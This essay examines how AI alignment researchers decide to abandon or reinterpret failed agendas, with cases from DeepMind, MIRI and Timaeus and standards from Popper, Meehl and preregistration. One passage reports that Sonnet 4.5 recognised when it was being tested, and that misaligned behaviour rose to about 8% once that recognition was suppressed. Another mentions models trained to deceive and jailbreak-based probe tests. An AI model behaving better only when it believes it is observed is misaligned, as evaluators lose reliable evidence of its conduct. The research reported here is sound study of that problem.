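Google DeepMind's interpretability team came much closer to abandoning an agenda. For much of 2024 it worked on sparse autoencoders, a method for turning the internal state of a neural network into something a person can read. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the method had performed worse than a much simpler one and that the team was scaling back work on sparse autoencoders.

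At each step, a language model's state is a long list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers rarely stand for anything a person would recognise, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite the list *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations that the autoencoder has learned, and each *f*, called a latent, measures how strongly that pattern is present. The autoencoder has many thousands of latents, but training pushes nearly all of them to zero for any given piece of text. It does this by minimising the error of the copy plus a penalty for each latent in use. A larger penalty gives a shorter description and a worse copy. If all goes well, each nonzero latent stands for one recognisable thing, such as a question mark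 or a threat of violence.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so Smith and colleagues could not check an autoencoder's output directly and tested it indirectly instead. They reasoned that if the method would one day be good enough for ambitious uses, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, it should already allow something useful that other methods do not. They tested it on detecting users who ask a chatbot for something harmful.

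The simpler method is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. It learns its weights from examples that people have labelled. Smith and colleagues compared this probe, which uses all the activations, with probes that could use only one or a few latents.

They expected the latents to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental clues in its training examples, whereas one that uses a few meaningful latents should depend on what makes a request harmful. To check this, they trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 that differed in kind. Some came from other collections of requests. Others used jailbreaks (tricks to get a model to drop its restrictions) that had not appeared in training. The test also included harmless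 requests made to look harmful, such as one that gave the model a dangerous-sounding text and asked only for synonyms of its key words.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, on a scale where 1 means always ranking a harmful request above a harmless one and 0.5 means guessing. A probe with a single latent could not fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents did well on new examples of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to do especially well. Further training of the autoencoders on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

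A second comparison suggested part of the reason. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals. Performance fell by about 0.001 on the same scale on the training examples, but by about 0.05 on the unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder seems to have lost information that the probe needed most when the requests changed.

The team acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. One of the best latents responded to question marks, which led the researchers to realise that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental clues, so the linear probe benefited from cleaner data that the autoencoders had helped to produce. The team thought it could plausibly have found the clues in other ways, and cited another group that had done so using simpler methods.

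### Why the team cut back, and how far

Smith and colleagues found the results of their probing experiments disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They saw several possible explanations. Harmful intent might be too messy for any short list of concepts to capture. The autoencoders might have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some. The accidental clues might have had latents of their own, so that a short list was as likely to include a clue as a real sign of harm. After the test, the team was unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should win. Anyone who wanted to carry on as before could have used these doubts as an excuse.

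The pattern across several projects persuaded the team. Other groups had found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at probing, at making a model forget dangerous knowledge and at steering its behaviour. No single failure proved much, because each task might have suited the method badly. But if the method were the great advance people had hoped for, tasks where it beat the alternatives should not have been so hard to find.

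Weak results can add up. Suppose a true breakthrough would still fail any one such test 60% of the time, and a disappointing method would fail 90% of the time. One failure multiplies the odds that the method is disappointing by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a researcher who starts at even odds moves only to 60%. After four failures the odds are about 5 to 1, or 84%, if the tests are independent. They may well not be, since groups that use similar autoencoders will share the autoencoders' faults.

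Some of the evidence was positive. Smith and colleagues mention a study of requests to misuse biology in which autoencoders had a slight advantage, and they saw some promise in using autoencoders to audit models. A new version of the method had also made substantial progress on one known fault.

They stopped prioritizing basic research on the method and turned to other topics, including models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. They speculated that interpretability researchers as a whole had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But they also wrote that they were "not committing to giving up on SAEs" and did not think everyone else should stop. They could imagine returning if somebody made significant progress on the method's main faults, or if they found an especially important and manageable question.

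This was a well-explained partial exit, but not a kept promise. The team had a prediction before the test, but readers learned of it along with the result, and there is no sign that anyone had said publicly what the team would do if the prediction failed. Smith and colleagues also found it "unexpectedly hard" to say how much any success or failure on a practical task should change their minds. That is a respectable reason not to make a commitment, because a group that can't tell in advance how much a result would mean can't honestly say it would be decisive.

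The team could change course easily. Its members worked for a company and didn't need to win a new grant, and their next topics used much of the same expertise. Their exit is therefore little evidence of what a group of eight with a single grant would do.

### The wider pivot in December 2025

Nine months later, in December 2025, the same team announced that it had given up a larger ambition, its original aim of reverse-engineering neural networks more or less completely. It would instead work on whatever interpretability researchers could do to help make AGI safe, even if the work no longer looked like interpretability. The team said near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, though it could not rule out that more time and investment would achieve it.

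The announcement was more critical of the autoencoder work than the March report had been. The team now thought it had made significant tactical errors. It had judged its progress by how closely the autoencoders copied a model's activations for a given number of latents, but had never established how close a copy it needed. The team felt it had learned little about whether the method would work in the first six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 paper that had drawn many researchers to it, and far more from practical tasks. By the time of the announcement, it described its prediction about unfamiliar examples as largely false and said results on making models forget had been similarly poor. Much as in March, it thought autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. These are the team's judgements of its own work, but they reflect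 badly on its earlier choices, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate them.

To avoid a repeat, the team recommended that a researcher choose a practical task at the start of a project and ask whether success at it would really convince her that she had made progress towards the larger goal. If not, she should find another task. This is about half of an advance commitment, because she decides beforehand what success would mean but not what she would do after a failure.

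The team based its new approach partly on work at Anthropic, where researchers had solved a pressing problem with a very incomplete understanding of the model involved. The company's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers weakened the activation pattern linked to this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

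A commenter objected to the announcement's style of argument. He thought that asking how research will prove useful, and preferring work that should produce results within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries, because those tend to come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them. He also saw the pivot as another sign that alignment researchers had stopped trying to solve the problem and were settling for small improvements. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people sincerely expect such work to reduce the danger substantially.

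The objection, if right, could justify researchers who make no commitments, but it is much stronger for those who don't yet have a central idea. A curious researcher who has one can often say what evidence would count against it, even if she can't say how it will be useful. Darwin could not have foreseen modern genetics, yet in *On the Origin of Species* he wrote that if anyone could show a complex organ that could not have formed by many slight modifications, "my theory would absolutely break down". A researcher who has only a sense that something is worth looking into may not be able to say what would show that her work won't help. Much of alignment theory may still be at that stage, as Wentworth thought in 2021.

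### MIRI's research push of 2017 to 2020

MIRI's change of course in 2020 was larger than DeepMind's, and outsiders know much less about it. In 2017 the institute began new research directions, which became its leaders' main hope. The following year it announced that it would keep most of its results private by default, to avoid helping anyone build dangerous AI sooner. In 2020 it told its supporters that this research had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

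MIRI did not know whether to blame its own execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the approach. If the execution was poor, another team could reasonably try the same thing. If the subject was very hard, the work might have needed ten years instead of three. Only a fault in the theory would be a reason for everyone to abandon the approach. A trigger written in 2017 might have helped distinguish these explanations, for example by specifying an intermediate result that a competent team ought to reach by 2019 if the theory was sound.

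MIRI is not publicly known to have set a trigger in advance for abandoning its research. Because the research was private, the public record would look the same whether MIRI had a trigger and followed it or had one and ignored it for a year. But MIRI did give up its main line of research after about three years and plainly called it a failure, despite having a strong identity and a founder's reputation at stake. This can't count as a kept commitment, but it is evidence against the view that pride nearly always keeps people from abandoning their research agendas.

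Outsiders drew their own lessons from MIRI's slow progress. In *The Plan*, a year after the announcement, Wentworth criticised MIRI's older published work on the theory of agents. He thought MIRI had asked slightly wrong questions in slightly wrong ways because it had been trying to design a safe AI rather than understand agents of every sort, from bacteria to markets. For instance, MIRI had studied agents that copy themselves by asking what a mathematical proof system could prove about its successor. Wentworth would have treated the problem as a first model of evolution, which researchers could then check against real organisms. He still called MIRI the best organisation at this sort of work. He blamed MIRI's approach rather than concluding that the theory of agents was a dead end, and he started a neighbouring agenda.

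### When the problem looks easier

Researchers can also change course because the problem has come to look easier. Even if none of its predictions fail, an agenda may become unnecessary because the danger it was meant to prevent turns out to be small or an easier method deals with it. A careful commitment would cover this, but people writing a trigger naturally think about how the work could fail, not how it could become unnecessary.

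In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth recalls giving roughly a 10% chance that AI systems will turn out well aligned if developers simply reward good behaviour and fix problems as they appear. If he came to put that chance at 90%, most of the reason for his agenda would be gone, even if all his theorems were correct. This estimate could serve as a trigger for abandoning the agenda, but he didn't describe it as one.

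He has twice revised his views because an obstacle came to look smaller. As a student, he told a professor that nobody should expect to understand evolved systems, since organisms did not evolve to be understandable. He changed his mind partly because a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon showed that the networks controlling genes are full of structures a person can understand. By analogy, the inside of a trained neural network might be understandable too. This change drew him towards his agenda.

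The second revision, described in his 2022 update, concerned corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Wentworth had mostly ignored the idea, partly because MIRI's attempts to define it mathematically had failed. When he went back to those attempts, he found them unimpressive. People had tried a few tricks that didn't work, and the one real barrier they had found didn't seem very large. He began to take corrigibility seriously as a possible target, but his daily work stayed the same, which suggests that good news about a problem, like bad news, can leave a researcher's work unchanged.

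When somebody does leave, outsiders often can't tell why. According to Skade's forum profile (2026), he worked on alignment from February 2022 to August 2025, first on the theory of agents and then on an agenda that drew on observations from linguistics and psychology. He then spent eight months exploring AI governance and public advocacy about the risks of AI. People who think the danger is small don't usually campaign about it, but the profile gives no reason for the change. He may have lost confidence in the agenda, decided that time was too short for it or preferred other work. Only in the first case would he have left because he thought the idea had failed, but a survey that counted departures would include all three.

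### What was said and what was done

None of these researchers or groups is known to have made a public promise to leave with a trigger, a date and an action. The table therefore contains no kept promises and no broken ones. (Developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training, is missing because people still dispute what happened to its predictions.)

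| Case | Said in public beforehand | What happened | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's time threshold | He would change strategy a great deal if AGI seemed about 18–24 months away | At the end of 2024 he expected about ten years, or two to three if he was wrong about the newest models | Stayed on foundations, and in 2025 planned to do so "until very late in the game" |
| Wentworth's algorithms | He hoped to demonstrate them in the first half of 2022 | They were not ready | Went back to theory within the same agenda |
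| Wentworth's forecast for the field | Researchers would agree on problems and tools within about five years | He had largely given up hope of this by the end of 2024 | Planned to do more of the work with his collaborator |
| DeepMind's autoencoder tests, March 2025 | No promise known; the team published its prediction with the results | Linear probes did better, and other groups had poor results too | Cut back basic research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool |
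| DeepMind's wider pivot, December 2025 | No promise known | The team judged near-complete reverse-engineering to be far out of reach | Moved to practical safety problems |
| MIRI's research push, 2017–2020 | No promise known | MIRI judged that it had largely failed, for reasons it could not identify | Stopped making it the main effort |
| Skade's departure, August 2025 | No promise known | Reason unknown | Left alignment research and explored governance and advocacy |

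## When reinterpreting a failed prediction is legitimate

A founder who says that a bad result doesn't count against her agenda may be making excuses, or she may have found a real fault in the test. Readers need a way to judge her reinterpretation without knowing her motives.

### Excuses that are sometimes true

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts explain failed forecasts. From the mid-1980s he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked some of them how likely an event would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. By Bayes' rule, their answers determined how much they should later change their minds. Suppose an expert thinks the two views are equally likely, and says a coup has an 80% chance if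 her own view is right and a 20% chance if the rival view is. If no coup happens, her confidence in her own view should fall from 50% to 20%.

Experts who lost these bets usually changed their minds less than they should have by their own numbers. Tetlock's "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, moved less than the more eclectic "foxes". CXO Advisory, which reviews research for investors, lists three of the experts' excuses in its summary of the book: their timing was off, the event almost happened, or they had bad luck. Others blamed an outside shock or said the forecast's conditions were never met. Experts used such arguments much more after a failure than after a success.

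The excuse for a failed prediction is sometimes true. In 1995 Quebec voted to stay in Canada by 50.6% to 49.4%, and anyone who had forecast secession could fairly say that it almost happened. In 1758 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut predicted that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in the middle of the following April, give or take a month. It did so on 13 March, earlier than he predicted, but he had published his margin of error, and the comet's return still counted in favour of Newton's theory.

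Claims of bad luck or bad timing are easier to check over many forecasts than over one. If someone makes fifty forecasts at 70% confidence, about fifteen should fail, and the failures need explaining only if there are many more than that. If experts who say that only their timing was wrong are usually right, most of the events they predicted should happen within a few years. An alignment researcher with one agenda and two dated predictions has no such record, so other people have to judge each excuse on its own.

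### Popper's rule against ad hoc changes

Popper allowed scientists to change a theory after a failure if the change made the theory easier to refute. He objected to ad hoc changes, which only save the theory from refutation.

Karl Popper's example of a bad rescue came from physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and found nothing like the effect they expected. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz each suggested that objects shrink in their direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. In 1934 Popper dismissed this idea because he thought it had no testable consequences of its own.

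Popper was wrong to dismiss the shrinkage hypothesis as an empty excuse. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that shrinkage alone implies a result that a slightly different experiment could look for. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had published such an experiment in 1932 and had not found the result, so the hypothesis was testable and had already failed. If Popper could misjudge a famous case, a reader who has just seen a reinterpretation on a forum may well misjudge it too, so it is fairest to ask its author what would refute it.

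Popper cared less than people often assume about when or why someone thought of a hypothesis. Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that, by Popper's standards, a hypothesis could pass a genuine test even if a researcher had secretly picked it to fit the data. Other scientists would only have to agree that the result was improbable given what they already knew and that a serious rival theory predicted something different. Popper wanted investigators to agree in advance on what would refute a theory, but he let them revise that agreement at any time if criticism gave them a reason.

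Popper could be relaxed about motives because he expected other people to supply the criticism, through what he called "the friendly-hostile cooperation of scientists". That works well in a field with hundreds of competitors. In alignment, most of the people who know an agenda well enough to find flaws in a reinterpretation work on that agenda, so readers have more reason than Popper did to ask when the reinterpretation first appeared.

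### Meehl on earning a defence

Popper's rule is the same whatever a theory's record, but the American psychologist Paul Meehl thought past success should matter. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he accepts Lakatos's strategy of protecting a theory's core and changing something else, but only if the theory has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. He compares these successes to money in the bank. The change also has to leave the core alone, follow from the core's own ideas and lead to new predictions.

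Meehl suggested a rough score for how well a prediction has done. Let *S* be the whole range of results that people would think possible without the theory, *I* the width of the range that the theory allows, and *D* the distance by which the result misses that range:

score = (1 − *I*/*S*) × (1 − *D*/*S*)

The first factor is higher the more outcomes a theory rules out, and the second is higher the closer its prediction is to the result. Suppose results can fall anywhere from 0 to 100 and the true figure is 75. A theory that predicted 60 to 70 missed by 5 and scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A theory that predicted 10 to 90 was correct but scores only 0.20 × 1 = 0.20. A narrow prediction that just misses can therefore score much higher than a broad one that is correct, provided that nobody chose the scale after seeing the result.

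The chain-of-thought group might have earned trust by predicting, in 2026, the coverage scores of three untested models to within five points when other researchers' guesses varied widely. If the group then blamed the grading model for the low scores in 2028, outsiders would have good reason to consider that explanation. They would have much less reason if the group's only success was a prediction that some models would go on writing some readable text.

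Meehl's standard is harsh on young agendas, which have had no time to build up credit. Applied strictly, it would rule out defending most alignment research, including whichever parts are correct. Meehl was writing about a different problem, which he described in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978): theories in parts of psychology are neither refuted nor confirmed, and just fade away as people lose interest. In another 1990 paper, he asked whether the evidence for a theory might be such a mess that psychologists should "give it up as a bad job" and work on something else. For an agenda with no credit yet, a reasonable compromise is a short defence with a deadline. The group could have a year to produce one precise success, with no right to a second extension.

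### Whether it matters that the result came first

A reinterpretation nearly always fits the failed result, since its author knew the result when she wrote it. Philosophers call this accommodation, in contrast to prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that only predicted evidence could support a hypothesis. John Maynard Keynes thought the order made no difference, because the logical relation between a theory and the evidence is the same whichever came first.

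Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), take a position between these two. They attribute the problem to overfitting, or bending a theory to match accidents in the data. A curve with enough bends will pass through any set of points but then miss the next one. They tentatively suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when the researcher does nothing to guard against overfitting.

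A reader can give a late reinterpretation more credit the less freedom its author had. Suppose an agenda has produced eight yes-or-no results, some of them bad, and a researcher proposes a revised claim that matches all eight. If revising it involved three yes-or-no choices, such as whether it covers small models, she could have written 2³ = 8 versions. Eight results can come out in 2⁸ = 256 ways. If each result were a coin toss, the chance that any of her versions would fit is at most 8/256, or about 3%, so her success is impressive even though she knew the results. With six choices the chance could be as high as 25%, and with eight she could perhaps have fitted any set of results.

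When a failed prediction triggers a commitment to abandon an agenda, the researcher usually has only one result to explain, and adjusting a single assumption is enough to explain it. A reinterpretation offered just after the test therefore gets little support from fitting that result. It starts to deserve credit if it also explains older results that had puzzled people.

Readers also can't see how many versions she tried before she published one. A claim recorded before the test avoids this problem, because nobody could have fitted it to a result that did not exist yet. But a claim someone thinks of after the test can still have strong support. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives the example of a DNA match. Police may have no suspect until they find the match, which is then also the evidence against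 him. It's good evidence because a match would be extremely unlikely if he had not left the sample.

### Departing from a plan for good reasons

Scientists who preregister a study make a dated record of their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before they see the data. Preregistration is the closest thing in ordinary science to an advance commitment, and researchers have thought hard about when scientists may depart from it.

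Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, discusses five reasons to deviate from a plan: an unforeseen event, a mistake in the plan, an omission from it, a violated assumption that nobody had tested, and a false auxiliary hypothesis. Most of these could affect the chain-of-thought group. The public ranking it named might close down, or the commitment might not specify what to do when two runs of the same model give different scores. Either problem would justify changing the procedure, but neither would support the claim that the agenda had survived. Only a false auxiliary hypothesis would give the group a reason to think that the low scores were misleading. For example, the group might have assumed that its grading model was accurate when it marked clear abbreviations too harshly.

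Lakens asks how a departure affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test. He uses Mayo's sense of severity, in which a claim has passed a severe test if it probably would have failed had it been false. A departure can make a test more or less severe. Suppose the agenda has no future, but any one grading model has a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. If the group tries up to three independent graders and stops at the first pass, the chance of a mistaken pass rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Replacing a bad grader with one that an outsider has checked against human readers could instead lower that chance.

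Rubin objects that even well-meant departures from the plan make the error rate impossible to calculate. A researcher who is willing to repair her test whenever something unexpected turns up would have made different repairs with different data, and nobody can count the tests she might have run. Devezer and colleagues, in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, warn of the opposite danger, that a strict reading of a preregistration can lock researchers into a faulty plan.

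Rubin's objection is serious for statisticians who want to know how often a procedure would err over many repetitions. The group will run its test only once, against an arbitrary threshold, so the test has no exact error rate for a repair to invalidate. But the group still has to worry about repairing only the tests it fails. If its members would have accepted high scores from the same grader without checking them, the repair makes the test more lenient, even if the reason for it is good.

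A deviation alone is poor evidence of bad faith, because most preregistered work deviates from its plan. Rubin collects psychology studies in which 59% to 93% of preregistered work deviated in some way, and his average across five fields is about three-quarters. Willroth and Atherton (2024) think there are many legitimate reasons to deviate, and want researchers to document and report their deviations. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* also argues for preregistering the auxiliary assumptions along with the hypothesis.

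### The price of a vague reading

Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes, and a rival theory treats them as equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.1. The agenda's theory gives one outcome a probability of 0.8. If that outcome occurs, the odds on the theory against its rival go up by a factor of 0.8/0.1 = 8. From even odds, the theory rises to 89%. (Popper's own measure of severity works in much the same way. He divided the probability of a result given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given the background knowledge alone.)

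A looser reading of the theory assigns a probability of 0.125 to each of eight outcomes, including the first. If any of these eight occurs, the factor is only 1.25, which raises the theory's probability from 50% to 56%. The looser reading is much harder to refute, so its successful predictions provide little evidence for it.

A researcher who is unsure which reading is right can publish both beforehand and give them equal weight. The table shows the factor by which each outcome multiplies the odds on the theory, assuming that under the strict reading the other nine outcomes share the remaining 0.2 probability equally.

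| Outcome | Strict reading | Looser reading | Both, on record beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the strict reading favours | 8 | 1.25 | 4.6 |
| One of the seven others the looser reading allows | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| One of the two it rules out | 0.22 | 0 | 0.11 |

A researcher who chooses her reading after seeing the result multiplies the odds on her theory by 8 when the favoured outcome occurs and by 1.25 when one of the seven others does. In effect she has given the favoured outcome a probability of 0.8 and the seven others 0.125 each. These add up to 1.675, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. Even if the rival theory is true, she will multiply the odds on her own theory by 1.675 on average with each experiment, and by nearly 8 over four experiments. A researcher who sticks to any one column gains nothing on average when the rival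 is true. One who publishes both readings therefore gives up almost half of the gain from a direct hit, and has to lower her confidence if one of the seven others occurs.

Many theories are much looser than this. Meehl (1998) counted the explanations available to a psychoanalyst who interprets a dream in terms of a need, a defence against it and an object (roughly, the person or thing the need concerns). With 20 needs, 20 defences and 40 objects, there are 16,000 combinations, and an analyst with a little ingenuity can usually find one that fits. The claim that interpretability will turn out to be useful for safety may allow nearly as many outcomes.

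### Six questions to ask

These standards suggest six questions to ask about any reinterpretation, some necessary and some suggestive. A bad answer to any necessary question is enough to reject the reinterpretation, while answers to the suggestive questions only make it more or less believable.

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Was the reading on record beforehand? | Suggestive |
| What does it now forbid? | Necessary |
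| Can anyone test it separately? | Suggestive |
| Did confidence in the agenda fall? | Necessary, unless independent evidence shows that the test was faulty |
| Would the researcher allow a rival the same move? | Suggestive |
| Who decided? | Suggestive |

Suppose that in June 2028 the eight members in the invented commitment reinterpret their failed prediction. They say the agenda was only ever about dangerous plans, which still appear in the text, and that coverage fell because models now skip routine steps.

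If the researchers published the same distinction in 2026, it probably isn't an excuse. The distinction might still be true if they didn't, since people sometimes notice a badly drafted sentence only when something goes wrong. A record from 2026 would be weak evidence, though, if it also listed twenty other reasons low scores might not count.

The members then have to say what result would prove them wrong. They might make a new prediction, for example that when testers give a model a harmful goal that takes several steps to carry out, its written reasoning will reveal the plan at least 90% of the time. If they can't name any such result, they are moving the goalposts.

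They can also test the claim that models are only skipping routine steps. Human readers could go through a sample of the reasoning and mark what is missing. In the earlier Bayesian example, one failure with a doubtful auxiliary lowered a researcher's confidence in the core from 0.70 to 0.54. If a separate check shows that the auxiliary was false, she can return to 0.70, because the failure was then equally likely whether or not the core was true. If the check shows that the auxiliary was sound, she has to give up the core, because in that example the bad result could not happen if both were true. After the failure, she should expect a 23% chance of having to give up the core if she agrees to the check, which is a serious risk. A separate test isn't always necessary, since none may be available for years and the reinterpretation can instead make another prediction that could fail.

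Until such a check has cleared the core, confidence should fall at least a little. The low scores were more likely if the agenda was failing than if it was working, and a member who is as hopeful in July as she was in May has ignored them. It is hard to verify that members have lowered their confidence unless they published their probabilities beforehand, which few researchers do. Their plans are a rough substitute. If all eight carry on with the same projects and ask for the same budget, they probably haven't lowered their confidence much.

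The question about a rival guards against the habit Tetlock found in experts of looking for flaws in a test mainly when the result went against them. If the members once dismissed another method because it failed a test with an unchecked grading model, they can't fairly excuse their own failure on the same grounds. The rival should have a similar record, since Meehl's argument allows more reinterpretation for a theory with a better one. The answer is often a guess about what the group would have said, so it can't settle much on its own.

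Finally, a judge who doesn't depend on the agenda is more likely to give an unwelcome answer, though she may understand the work less well. The group's members could be right about the routine steps even if no outsider agreed. An outside judge is much less important when researchers rule against their own work, as DeepMind's interpretability team did.

If the members had good answers to all six questions, they could reasonably keep believing in the agenda. They would still have to leave by 1 December 2028 or openly revise their commitment, because it made no exception for a good explanation of the scores.

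## Two disputed reinterpretations: phase transitions and the learning of human values

Alignment researchers have had at least two public disputes like the one the chain-of-thought group would face. In one, interpretability researchers expected neural networks to learn in phase transitions, found changes that could be gradual, and called these changes "developmental stages" instead. In the other, a critic said that language models had weakened part of MIRI's argument that alignment is hard, and MIRI's researchers replied that he had misread the argument.

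### Six months to see whether an agenda "has legs"

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms in a neural network during training. It takes its name from developmental biology, which explains an animal by following its growth from an embryo. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed following a network from one phase transition to the next, hoping that the sequence of transitions would explain the finished network. One of their main examples was induction heads, components of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time.

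They didn't think that everything a network knows arrives in phase transitions. Their working hypothesis was that enough of it does to make transitions a good way of organising the subject, and they listed four ways in which the agenda could fail:

- Transitions are too infrequent, and networks acquire most of their important structure gradually, with no clear marker of the change.
- They are too frequent, and nobody can tell which ones matter.
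- They are too large, so researchers have to reinterpret most of the network after each one.
- They are too isolated from one another to add up to an account of the finished network.

None of the four included a number. Hoogland and colleagues planned six months of "sanity checks", after which they expected to have a clear idea of whether the agenda "has legs" and to publish an extended update. They committed to deciding by a certain date but did not promise to abandon the agenda.

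### Two meanings of "phase transition"

Developers usually train a network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps. Sometimes the network's performance improves abruptly within relatively few steps, which machine-learning researchers often call a phase transition.

Singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, uses the term "phase transition" differently. It describes an ideal learner that spreads probability over all possible parameter settings and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as it sees more examples. A Bayesian phase transition occurs when most of the probability shifts abruptly from one region of settings to another.

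The jump depends on a measure of complexity called the learning coefficient, λ. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the volume of parameter settings whose loss (a measure of error) is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε to the power λ. Suppose a model has two parameters, *x* and *y*. If the loss is *x*² + *y*², both must be near zero, the allowed area is proportional to ε, and λ is 1. If the loss is *x*², *y* can be anything, the allowed strip has a width proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. Simpler solutions leave more parameters free and have a lower λ.

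After *n* examples, the ideal learner favours the region with the lowest value of roughly

*nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the average loss and the logarithm is natural. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and a λ of 30. The simple solution wins at first, and the two draw level at about 1,460 examples. If the learner considers only these two, it gives the complex solution less than a 1% chance after 1,400 examples and about 98% after 1,500.

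That is abrupt when measured in examples, but the formula doesn't predict whether a real training run would take ten steps or ten thousand to get from one solution to the other.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged in July 2023 that these were different kinds of transition. They conjectured that most of the abrupt changes seen in training were also Bayesian transitions, because the shape of the loss governs both. They had verified the details by hand only in a toy model.

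After Timaeus, a research organisation for this work, was announced in October 2023, a commenter asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy models. The commenter knew of many S-shaped loss curves, in which error falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but thought these could have other causes. The commenter wanted people who used the term "phase transition" to say whether they meant such a curve or something more precise.

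A researcher on the project replied that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions outside toy models, though he was reasonably confident that they existed. He added that the later solution should have a higher λ than the earlier one, which could be checked. If both the loss and λ fell, the formula would favour the later solution from the start and would not predict a jump. He put this stricter meaning on record while the group was still analysing larger systems, before it had results.

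### From transitions to stages

In February 2024, about seven months after the agenda appeared, Timaeus reported that its researchers had tracked λ during the training of two small transformers, a language model with 3 million parameters and a model with 50,000 that solved regression problems. They found "hidden" transitions in both. These were consistent with Bayesian transitions but "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps", so the researchers had begun to call them developmental stages. The researchers were now "substantially more confident" in the agenda.

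*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages in a language model's training. The model first learned common pairs of words or word fragments, and then longer patterns. Next it began to form components that attend to the previous fragment, followed by induction heads. Researchers had not yet determined the main changes in the fifth stage.

The best argument for the group is that its theory led it to something new. Changes in λ revealed boundaries that did not show up in the loss, and four of the five stages corresponded to something recognisable. This is what Lakatos wanted from a programme's revisions. The group had also defined its transitions by SLT from the beginning. In July 2023, Hoogland told a commenter that this emphasis was the main difference between the agenda and an earlier proposal to study networks during training. When the group announced Timaeus, it also warned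 that simple measurements might miss some transitions.

However, one of the July post's three reasons to study phase transitions was that they are "easy to find", which isn't true of a transition that is slow and leaves no trace in the loss. The group's third reason for hope, that transitions in different networks might fall into the same few classes, doesn't depend on transitions being fast, but an important argument about safety does. John Wentworth, commenting on the July post, thought it understated the case for studying transitions. He argued that they matter most for safety because a model changes slowly enough between them for people to see where its behaviour is heading, while at a transition their extrapolations suddenly fail.

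Wentworth's argument doesn't apply to a change that takes thousands of steps. A slow change could still be dangerous if nobody was measuring the right thing, but that is a different argument, which the February report did not make.

The evidence was also narrower than planned. In July the group planned to study examples ranging from vision to code, but the results it listed in February came from toy models, simplified linear networks and the two transformers. In the same report, Timaeus said it had money until October and was still raising funds. The researchers had reason to be enthusiastic, but their salaries depended on the agenda they were judging.

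### How much the agenda still needs transitions

Later results support the measurements more than they support the original bet on phase transitions. Early in 2025, Timaeus reported that it could estimate λ in models with billions of parameters. It also wrote that small language models pass through distinct stages "as we hypothesized in our original post". The original hypothesis was about phase transitions, so this is a fair summary only if the stages are Bayesian phase transitions. The group later said that they were, though the February 2024 report had used only the weaker phrase "consistent with".

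Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who reviewed the July post more than a year after it appeared, called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, but she was not convinced that phase transitions should be at its centre. She thought SLT might explain why networks can handle unseen examples, with or without phase transitions, and that this would matter more. She also wanted closer study of the link between the ideal learner and SGD, which the theory had not yet established. Without that link, results about the ideal learner might have little bearing on actual trained networks.

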